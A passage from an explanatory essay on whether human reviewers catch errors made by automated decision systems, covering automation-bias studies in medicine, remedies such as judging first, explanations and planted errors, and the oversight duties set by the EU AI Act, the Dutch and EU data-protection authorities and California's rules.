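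That is a clear gain for a hospital whose physicians previously worked alone. For a hospital that already relies on CORA and wants physicians to review its answers, the relevant comparison is with CORA alone. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5 per cent), more often than the physicians' final answers were.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
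| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

As reviewers, the physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors but changed 67 of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised the total errors from 92 to 128. In most of those 67 cases, the physician had made a mistake of their own and stuck to it, rather than reviewing carelessly.

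In this experiment, CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model. It scored 93 per cent with GPT-5 on a larger set of similar questions, and newer models may do better still. If physicians reviewed a more accurate version in the same way, they would correct fewer errors and change more right answers to wrong ones, by the same arithmetic as in the loan example.

These results do not show that hospitals should remove the physician. She and the software had the same facts, but a nurse on a ward may notice a dialysis catheter that the software has no record of. In its experiment, the Joint Research Centre also deliberately gave the models and the professionals the same information about applicants. Such experiments therefore remove one of a reviewer's main advantages. They fairly test a reviewer who sees only what is on the screen, such as the hiring manager with her dashboard, but they probably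 underestimate one who can examine the person.

### Remedies that change what the reviewer sees

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the output should protect their independence, since people tend to anchor on a figure once they have seen it. All the physicians in the CORA study judged first, but they still gave up their own answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of the order directly with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed less often with the AI afterwards, whether its advice was right or wrong, so judging first does not necessarily make reviewers more accurate.

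Having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's answer saves no time, but it leaves a record of what they thought beforehand. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists judged mammograms on their own and then reassessed them with AI. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves. An employer that stores only the final answer can't tell whether the AI changed a reviewer's rating or confidence, or why.

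Explanations are a more popular remedy, and the evidence for them is mixed. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). Some worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who received the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone. The other two formats brought no clear gain.

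Spitzer and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also had better advice. Where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time in either format. The reasoning still showed an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, but the advantage was not significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

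The list of five was the most dangerous format. When its first diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed that diagnosis 80 per cent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages people from considering anything not on it. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy. *AI Consilium* reports that visual explanations did not remove the harm.

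Showing reviewers citations can do more harm than showing none. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, she kept her answer in 23 of 25 cases if she thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer. If she thought at least one did, she kept hers in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign supporting citations at random, and a physician who finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Citations also helped physicians accept right answers. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, she switched to the right answer in 77 per cent of cases if she thought a source supported it and in 34 per cent if she thought none did.

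Reviewers can use a confidence score to decide which recommendations to check more closely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians with AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, and a numerical confidence rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the rating by averaging ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them.

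This trial is the best evidence here for a remedy that an organisation could add to a current system, but the size of the benefit is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points). The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either might be responsible for the benefit. The rating can alert a physician only to errors that the other models do not share. If they all miss the same rare disease, she sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which could reassure her as CORA's citations did.

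### Remedies that change the reviewer's work

The doctors' guidance and the Home Office's IPIC tool both require more explanation for disagreement than for agreement. Asking for a reason either way would remove that imbalance, but it is less certain that it would catch more errors. The closest evidence is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), which found that people in a simulated cockpit made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Being accountable for accuracy is not quite the same as having to give a reason, because a hurried reviewer can just write "agree with score". If each reason takes 30 seconds, 300 files take an extra two and a half hours.

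There is limited evidence that a reviewer with 40 seconds per file would catch more errors if given more time. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 7 per cent of cases, they abandoned a correct first estimate because of wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it appeared to make the resulting errors worse.

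In Qazi's 2025 study, physicians had 75 minutes for six cases, or twelve and a half minutes each. They had far more time than Cigna's doctors, but flawed advice still misled them. The pathology study imposed a deadline for one image, which is different from tiredness after 200 files. To learn the effect of a lower caseload, an employer could randomly assign some reviewers half as many files per shift and compare how many known errors each group catches.

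Employers can keep reviewers alert by planting errors among the real files. Experiments on visual search explain why this might work. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered images for objects missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) later found that people missed fewer rare targets after short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback.

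In the same study, rarity changed how readily people reported a target, but not how well they could tell targets from other items. Practice of this kind may therefore make a reviewer override more right outputs as well as more wrong ones. That could do more harm than good in the loan example, where 95 per cent of the software's decisions are right.

Planted errors are still useful for measurement. If a caseworker reviews 60 files a day and her office plants errors in three of them, she will see 60 planted errors in 20 working days. If she catches 24, her catch rate is 40 per cent, which is a far better measure of her work than an override rate. The planted files take up 5 per cent of her day, and the office has to remove them before they affect anyone. A second person also needs to judge a sample of her overrides independently, to find out how many correct outputs she wrongly changes. EU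 Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and planted errors could supply some of it.

Planted errors can only test reviewers on mistakes that somebody has thought of. An office can plant a miscalculated income to learn whether a caseworker checks the sums, but it would have to invent a claimant to learn whether she asks why a document is missing.

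All these remedies depend on reviewers keeping their skills. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automation wears down the abilities needed for oversight. Most trials last a single session, so they cannot detect this. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them practise the work without assistance, but do not test these measures.

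### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Drawing on earlier research on reviewers, Green argued that all these policies depend on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones, and that the evidence suggests people cannot do this reliably.

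Green also objects that such policies let an agency answer criticism of an inaccurate or unjust tool by saying that an official has the last word. The requirement then makes the tool look acceptable without improving it. Like Wagner and Elish, Green warns that the official may take the blame for any harm, but he directs his criticism at lawmakers. In his view, because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes, lawmakers permit tools they would otherwise have to confront.

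He proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight it plans. The public and its elected representatives would then have to review and approve the agency's case before it could use the algorithm. Before job centres began sorting the unemployed, for instance, Poland's government would have had to test whether clerks corrected wrong profiles, instead of learning afterwards that the clerks rarely changed any.

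People can sometimes oversee algorithms. Physicians in the CORA study kept their right answers in 31 of 48 cases when CORA was wrong, and call screeners in Allegheny County departed more often from miscalculated scores than from correct ones. Green's proposal doesn't depend on the claim that people never can. If reviewers do well in one office and badly in another, an agency has even more reason to find out how its own reviewers do. The European Data Protection Supervisor shares some of Green's doubt, and in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) it calls many assumptions about human monitoring overly optimistic.

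A better objection is that these trials need many cases. To observe how reviewers treat 50 errors from a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, an agency needs about 1,000 cases with known answers. A national tax authority can assemble these, but a small town's welfare office may not be able to. Several towns that use the same tool could share a trial, provided their staff work under similar conditions. Another objection is that democratic approval offers less protection to groups that the majority distrusts, such as people suspected of benefit fraud. Green also wrote about governments, so applying his proposal to a private bank or employer would require a different approving body.

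### Review for reasons other than accuracy

Green's critics can also reply that catching errors is only one of the purposes of review that Crootof and colleagues list. An official can explain a decision, hear facts that no form covers, and treat the claimant as someone she owes an answer. *Better together* (2025), an article on the EU AI Act, calls human involvement a normative and political choice that a society might make even if machines could do all the oversight.

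On this view, a reviewer who is slightly less accurate than the software may still be worth having. Someone who loses her housing benefit may reasonably want to put her case to a person who can change the result. But this argument does not support the kind of review that Green criticizes, in which a clerk approves a score without explaining anything to the claimant or hearing from her. A right to reasons and to a hearing before an official who can change the result would serve these purposes better than requiring a signature on every file, and it could exist alongside Green's test of the tool.

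Experiments can settle much of the factual dispute. They can measure how many errors reviewers catch, how many correct outputs they wrongly change, and whether a remedy affects either number. They could also test Green's claim about legitimacy. For instance, researchers could describe the same inaccurate tool to two groups and tell only one that an official approves each result. If that group finds the tool more acceptable even though the official changes nothing, the result would support Green's claim. Experiments can also test whether claimants feel more respected after a hearing.

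An experiment can count errors only when there is a right answer, and some decisions have no answer that everyone accepts. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, illustrate this with hiring. A software provider may define fairness by a statistical measure, but a reviewer who protects candidates' fundamental rights has to apply EU non-discrimination law, which depends more on context and judges' assessments. If the reviewer overrides a ranking that meets the provider's measure, a researcher using that measure would count the override as an error, but a court might find it correct.

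A trial also cannot determine how much accuracy a society should give up for a hearing. Suppose a benefits office makes 50 wrong decisions in 1,000 with software alone and 55 when officials hear every claimant first. People could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the hearings are worth five more wrong decisions.

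## What the EU AI Act and data-protection supervisors ask organisations to set up

If a competent officer genuinely reviews each loan application, the bank's decisions fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but not outside the EU AI Act. The Act classes software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk even if an officer reviews every score. It requires both the supplier and the bank to make sure that people can oversee the software. These duties are worded generally, and none applies before December 2027. Two data protection authorities have published more practical, non-binding advice.

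### Which uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Software can also be high-risk if it falls under other EU safety laws, including those for medical devices. Under those for medical devices, it is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the device before sale.

| Field | High-risk | Doubtful or outside |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should get, detecting cheating during tests | A detector that checks coursework written at home |
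| Employment | Filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits, monitoring performance | A program that only schedules interviews |
| Welfare | Public authorities' decisions on whether to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits and services | A calculation that only applies fixed rules |
| Health | Triage of emergency patients, eligibility for public healthcare, medical devices that need outside assessment | A scribe that only writes up what a doctor said |
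| Credit and insurance | Credit scores, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance | A private health insurer's refusal of a claim |

The last entry shows a surprising gap. A system like Cigna's, which marks claims for refusal, does not set a price or assess a new customer's risk, so a European insurer could argue that Annex III does not cover it.

The Act also applies only to AI, and its recitals exclude systems that just carry out rules written by people, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports that only a small number of the Dutch tax administration's more than 100 selection tools used machine learning to set or weight their criteria (*Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, 2025, the explanatory notes to its letter to the administration). Many of the others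 may not count as AI, but they can still produce solely automated decisions.

Adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk under the AI Act. Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or carry out a preparatory task. A credit score like SCHUFA's, which the company called preparatory, would not qualify, because the same provision makes any listed system that profiles people high-risk. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines with examples of what is and is not high-risk. These can clarify the exemption but cannot add one for systems with a reviewer.

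### Articles 14 and 26: the supplier's duties and the user's

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, Article 14(4) requires that the overseers be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
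- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The school's software gave a fifteen-year-old girl a score of 82 and proposed moving her to a basic course. The provider might help her teacher interpret the score by explaining on the screen that 82 is an estimate of the risk that she will fail the year and doesn't identify the reasons. The software also needs a way for the teacher to override the proposal and keep the girl on her course. A stop procedure has to let somebody prevent the software from sending any more changes to the school office.

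Article 14 gives the teacher these abilities but does not require her to use them on every pupil. Under the Act, a system could even decide cases by itself while a person watches and can intervene, although Article 22 of the GDPR would then also apply. The duty concerning automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because a reviewer may be aware of the bias and still have it. Physicians with 20 hours of training on AI still followed planted errors.

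The school's own duties as a deployer are in Article 26. It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. If a system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about people, the school must also tell them that it is using the system.

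Article 26 does not mention time. A court could treat time as part of "support", since a trained teacher with forty flags and one free hour to review them is badly supported, but a school could argue otherwise. Article 26 also does not forbid employers to penalise someone for overriding the system, whereas the Platform Work Directive forbids this for oversight staff. The automatic logs may not help much either, because they record events in the software, such as a score and a click, but not a teacher's conversation with a tutor.

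Public bodies, and some private ones, must also assess a listed system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight. A regulator can then compare that description with what the staff actually do.

### Article 86: an explanation even when a human decided

Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, but it does not have to be solely automated. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

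This would have helped the Uber driver whose request the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused because his case fell outside Article 22. It also removes one benefit of claiming human review, because the girl's parents could ask what the software contributed without first proving that her teacher approved its output without reviewing it. They might learn that three weeks of absence accounted for most of the score, and could then explain the absence.

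The Article 86 right does not cover a medical device that is high-risk only under the product rules, so a patient could not use it to ask about most hospital alerts. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for solely automated decisions. The Dutch authority has drafted separate guidelines on explaining those decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* reports that they distinguish general explanations of the process from specific ones. The parents would need a specific explanation, because a general statement that the software uses attendance would not tell them how much attendance had counted against their daughter.

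### What applies before December 2027

An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the postponed rules to define a high-risk system, so a person probably cannot rely on it before December 2027 either.

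A system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an old ranking tool for years without having to meet Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change.

Until the new rules apply, a rejected candidate or a flagged claimant has to rely on the GDPR, discrimination law and whatever rules govern the sector. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, including one on AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer cannot make such a system lawful by having a manager review its results. The European Data Protection Supervisor also thinks organisations should reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright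 instead of relying on reviewers to reduce the harm.

### The Dutch guidance under its four headings

The Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance in July 2025 on "meaningful human intervention", by which it mainly means meaningful human involvement. The guidance has four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the consultation draft from March, sets out the questions under each heading.

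The questions about people concern what a reviewer can add to the output. She should be able to consider facts that the algorithm lacks, and sometimes to contact the person concerned. In one example from the draft, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. The draft expects more here than the ICO's clocking-in example does. It also notes that contacting someone can burden them and that reviewers have their own biases. It suggests having a reviewer decide several cases before the algorithm does, then comparing the results.

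The draft's guidance on technology and design covers how a screen can steer a reviewer. A red risk score can suggest that someone has committed fraud when the software has only found an unusual pattern. If an office sorts its files alphabetically by town and runs out of time, people in Amsterdam may face more investigations than people in Zoetermeer. To break up routine, the office can add some randomly chosen people to those the algorithm selected, so that reviewers cannot assume something is wrong with every file.

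The process questions cover timing, workload, authority and support. The draft sets no minimum review time, because the right amount depends on the decision, but its questions include how many cases reviewers handle in a day and whether they have a quota. The draft distinguishes an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" from one that gives a teacher several pieces of information from which to draw her own conclusion. In the first case, the teacher can only correct the software's judgement. Reviewers must also be able to use their authority in practice. In one of the draft's examples, a manager sees at once that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown him how to change it.

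Governance is about who remains responsible. The organisation should write down how review works, test the system with the people who will use it, train them, and monitor the results. The draft recommends counting how often reviewers reject an output, but only as a starting point for further investigation. It also recommends planting errors, which it calls "mystery shopping". It warns that focusing on the reviewer can distract from a larger problem, such as a decision that is unethical however carefully someone reviews it.

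The Dutch Data Protection Authority presents its guidance as practical help in its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), and says in the draft that it is not a checklist. Some summaries exaggerate the guidance's legal force. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes it as requiring clear interfaces and manageable workloads. Several organisations asked about the document's legal status during the consultation, according to the authority's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025).

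The guidance still matters because Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens uses it to interpret Article 22, which is binding. In August 2025 the authority cited the guidance to the tax administration and warned that a decision may count as solely automated if time pressure or an unclear system hinders the official. The administration had reported human involvement for more than three-quarters of its selection tools and none for almost 15 per cent. The authority did not accept the first figure as proof of real review and told the administration to assess whether the involvement was meaningful. An organisation that ignores the guidance breaks no rule, but it may find its decisions harder to defend.

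### The EDPS report and checklist

The EDPS supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data and has no authority over national bodies such as hospitals or schools. Its 2025 report is useful because it describes how oversight fails and what an organisation could do about it, but it offers no legal interpretation.

The EDPS's most demanding suggestion is a presumption of automation. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it thinks the organisation should design oversight as if the system were deciding by itself. As an example, it cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That figure doesn't establish whether the officers were right, but under the presumption the police would have to find out, instead of pointing to the officers'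 power to disagree.

The report also explains how a second reviewer can do more than sign off on the first reviewer's decision. The two can work in sequence, with the second checking the first's decision, or in parallel, without knowing each other's decisions. If Uber's two employees in Krakow had worked in parallel, the company could have shown how often they independently reached different conclusions.

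In May 2026 the EDPS turned these ideas into a list of measures. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* is a self-assessment for EU institutions and states that it is not a formal test of compliance. An institution could comply with the law without ticking every box, and ticking them all would not guarantee compliance. Other organisations can use the checklist as a source of ideas.

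On workload, it proposes a maximum number of cases per shift, no other tasks during review, and rest periods after demanding decisions. The maximum helps only if the organisation bases it on how long a proper review takes. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes per file and has six hours for review, the limit should be 24 files. A limit of 100 would leave her less than four minutes for each.

As well as being able to override individual outputs, reviewers should have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system when they suspect a general fault, without risk of reprisal. If a call screener in Allegheny County had noticed a pattern in the miscalculated scores, stopping the system could have protected families whose cases her colleagues were handling. An employer might reasonably fear that one mistaken employee could halt a busy service, so it could let any reviewer pause the system briefly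 and have a senior colleague decide within the hour whether to restart it.

The checklist calls for organisations to record and analyse every override, and to audit a fixed sample of all decisions, for example 10 per cent. The sample is essential because an auditor who reads only the overrides would miss token review, which is found among the decisions that reviewers accepted. If an office makes 2,000 decisions a month and its reviewers override 40, a random 10 per cent sample contains about 4 overrides and 196 acceptances. The sample should include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes, so it would also reveal people whom the software wrongly left alone.

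Like an employer's spot checks, such audits do not protect anyone outside the sample. According to the 2025 report, harm may also have occurred before an auditor reads a file.

Finally, organisations should regularly plant anomalies, where this harms neither the people concerned nor the reviewers' work, and measure how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. Airport X-ray machines already do something similar, occasionally projecting a fictional weapon into the image of a bag and then showing the screener whether she caught it.

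Recording overrides can discourage reviewers from making them. According to the Dutch draft, a handbook for Polish job-centre clerks stated that the system would record any change they made, and a trainer warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Clerks then rarely changed a profile. They experienced the record as a way to control them, although it was meant to support control of the system. Recording acceptances in the same detail would reduce this effect, provided the organisation examined wrong acceptances as seriously as wrong overrides.

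### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy agency adopted binding rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including those on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when a business uses the technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making, which they define as using the output to make a decision without human involvement.

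To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. She must also review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The second requirement is the strongest. A hiring manager who looks only at a candidate's red score fails it, however well she understands the score. The requirement also goes further than the ICO's draft criterion, which refers to the data on which the decision was based. Other relevant information may come from outside the software. The Californian definition is easier to apply than the Dutch questions because a business must meet all three parts, whereas the Dutch authority leaves each organisation to work out which questions matter.

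California's test for human involvement sets no limit on workload and doesn't protect a reviewer who disagrees. It also preserves the incentive that Article 22 creates, because a business that involves a human avoids the duties to notify people in advance, explain the technology's use on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. The AI Act largely avoids this problem by attaching its duties to the use of the system, but it has no comparable test for whether a person really made a given decision. California's regulations cover only businesses under the state's privacy law, so they don't apply to public schools.

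### One hospital alert and one school flag

Suppose a hospital in the Netherlands uses a sepsis alert like the one Melissa Beebe received in Sacramento. The alert would probably be a medical device that needs outside assessment, so Articles 14 and 26 would apply from August 2028. The manufacturer would have to enable staff to understand the alert's limits, which should include telling them if it is unreliable in patients with leukaemia. Staff would also need to be able to disregard it.

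A protocol under which only a physician may cancel the blood test can comply with Article 26 if the hospital assigns oversight to the physician. She must then be reachable while the decision is still open, and she needs the nurse's observations as well as the alert. If the hospital names the nurse as the overseer but its protocol forbids her to disagree, she lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. Somebody must also be able to switch the alert off for the oncology ward if it keeps misreading the same kind of patient.

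The school's software falls under the earlier date, December 2027, because it assesses what level of education a pupil should receive. The exemption for preparatory tools does not apply, because the software profiles her. The school would have to tell the girl and her parents that it uses the software, assign a trained teacher to oversee it, and explain the software's role if they asked. Article 22 already applies if the teacher approves every flag without checking it.

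Both organisations would need more than a log of clicks to show that the review was real.

| What the record should show | Sepsis alert | School flag |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | The alert, the software version and the test results that triggered it | The score and the attendance figures behind it |
| What she added | When she examined the patient and what she found | What the tutor and the girl said about the absences |
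| What she thought independently | Her notes on the patient from before the alert | The course she recommended before seeing the score |
| Whether she could refuse | The protocol, and what happened after earlier refusals | Whether the timetable stayed the same after each rejection |
| Whether she had time | Alerts and patients per nurse on that shift | Flags per teacher and the hours set aside for them |

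Such records can disprove a claim of review more easily than they can prove one. The teacher has 41 flags, including the girl's. If asking the tutor and talking to the pupil take 20 minutes, all 41 need almost 14 hours. A timetable that gives the teacher two hours leaves under three minutes per pupil, which is too little for a proper review, whatever the school's written policy. A timetable that gives the teacher 14 hours shows only that a proper review was possible.

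Planted errors could supply better evidence, but they are hard to use in these two settings. A hospital can't safely invent a sepsis patient on a busy ward, so it would have to run the test in a simulation, where nurses may be more alert than on a real night shift. A teacher would notice an invented pupil at once. The school could instead give her anonymous files from another school, some with wrong scores, but that would test how she reads the information on screen and not how she applies her knowledge of her own pupils, which is why her review is useful.

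Even a good result describes how a reviewer usually works, so it can't establish that she thought about this patient or this girl. A written reason is some evidence that she did, but she may have written it after accepting the output, and a judgement recorded beforehand shows only that she once had her own view. Nobody can repeat her review without the score to see whether she would have decided differently.

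A question the teacher did not ask is the hardest thing to detect. Suppose she spends 20 minutes on the girl's file, checks every absence against the register, and writes a careful reason for moving the girl to the basic course, but never speaks to the tutor. The record would show that a trained reviewer had enough time, full authority and accurate data, but not that the girl's mother had been in hospital.
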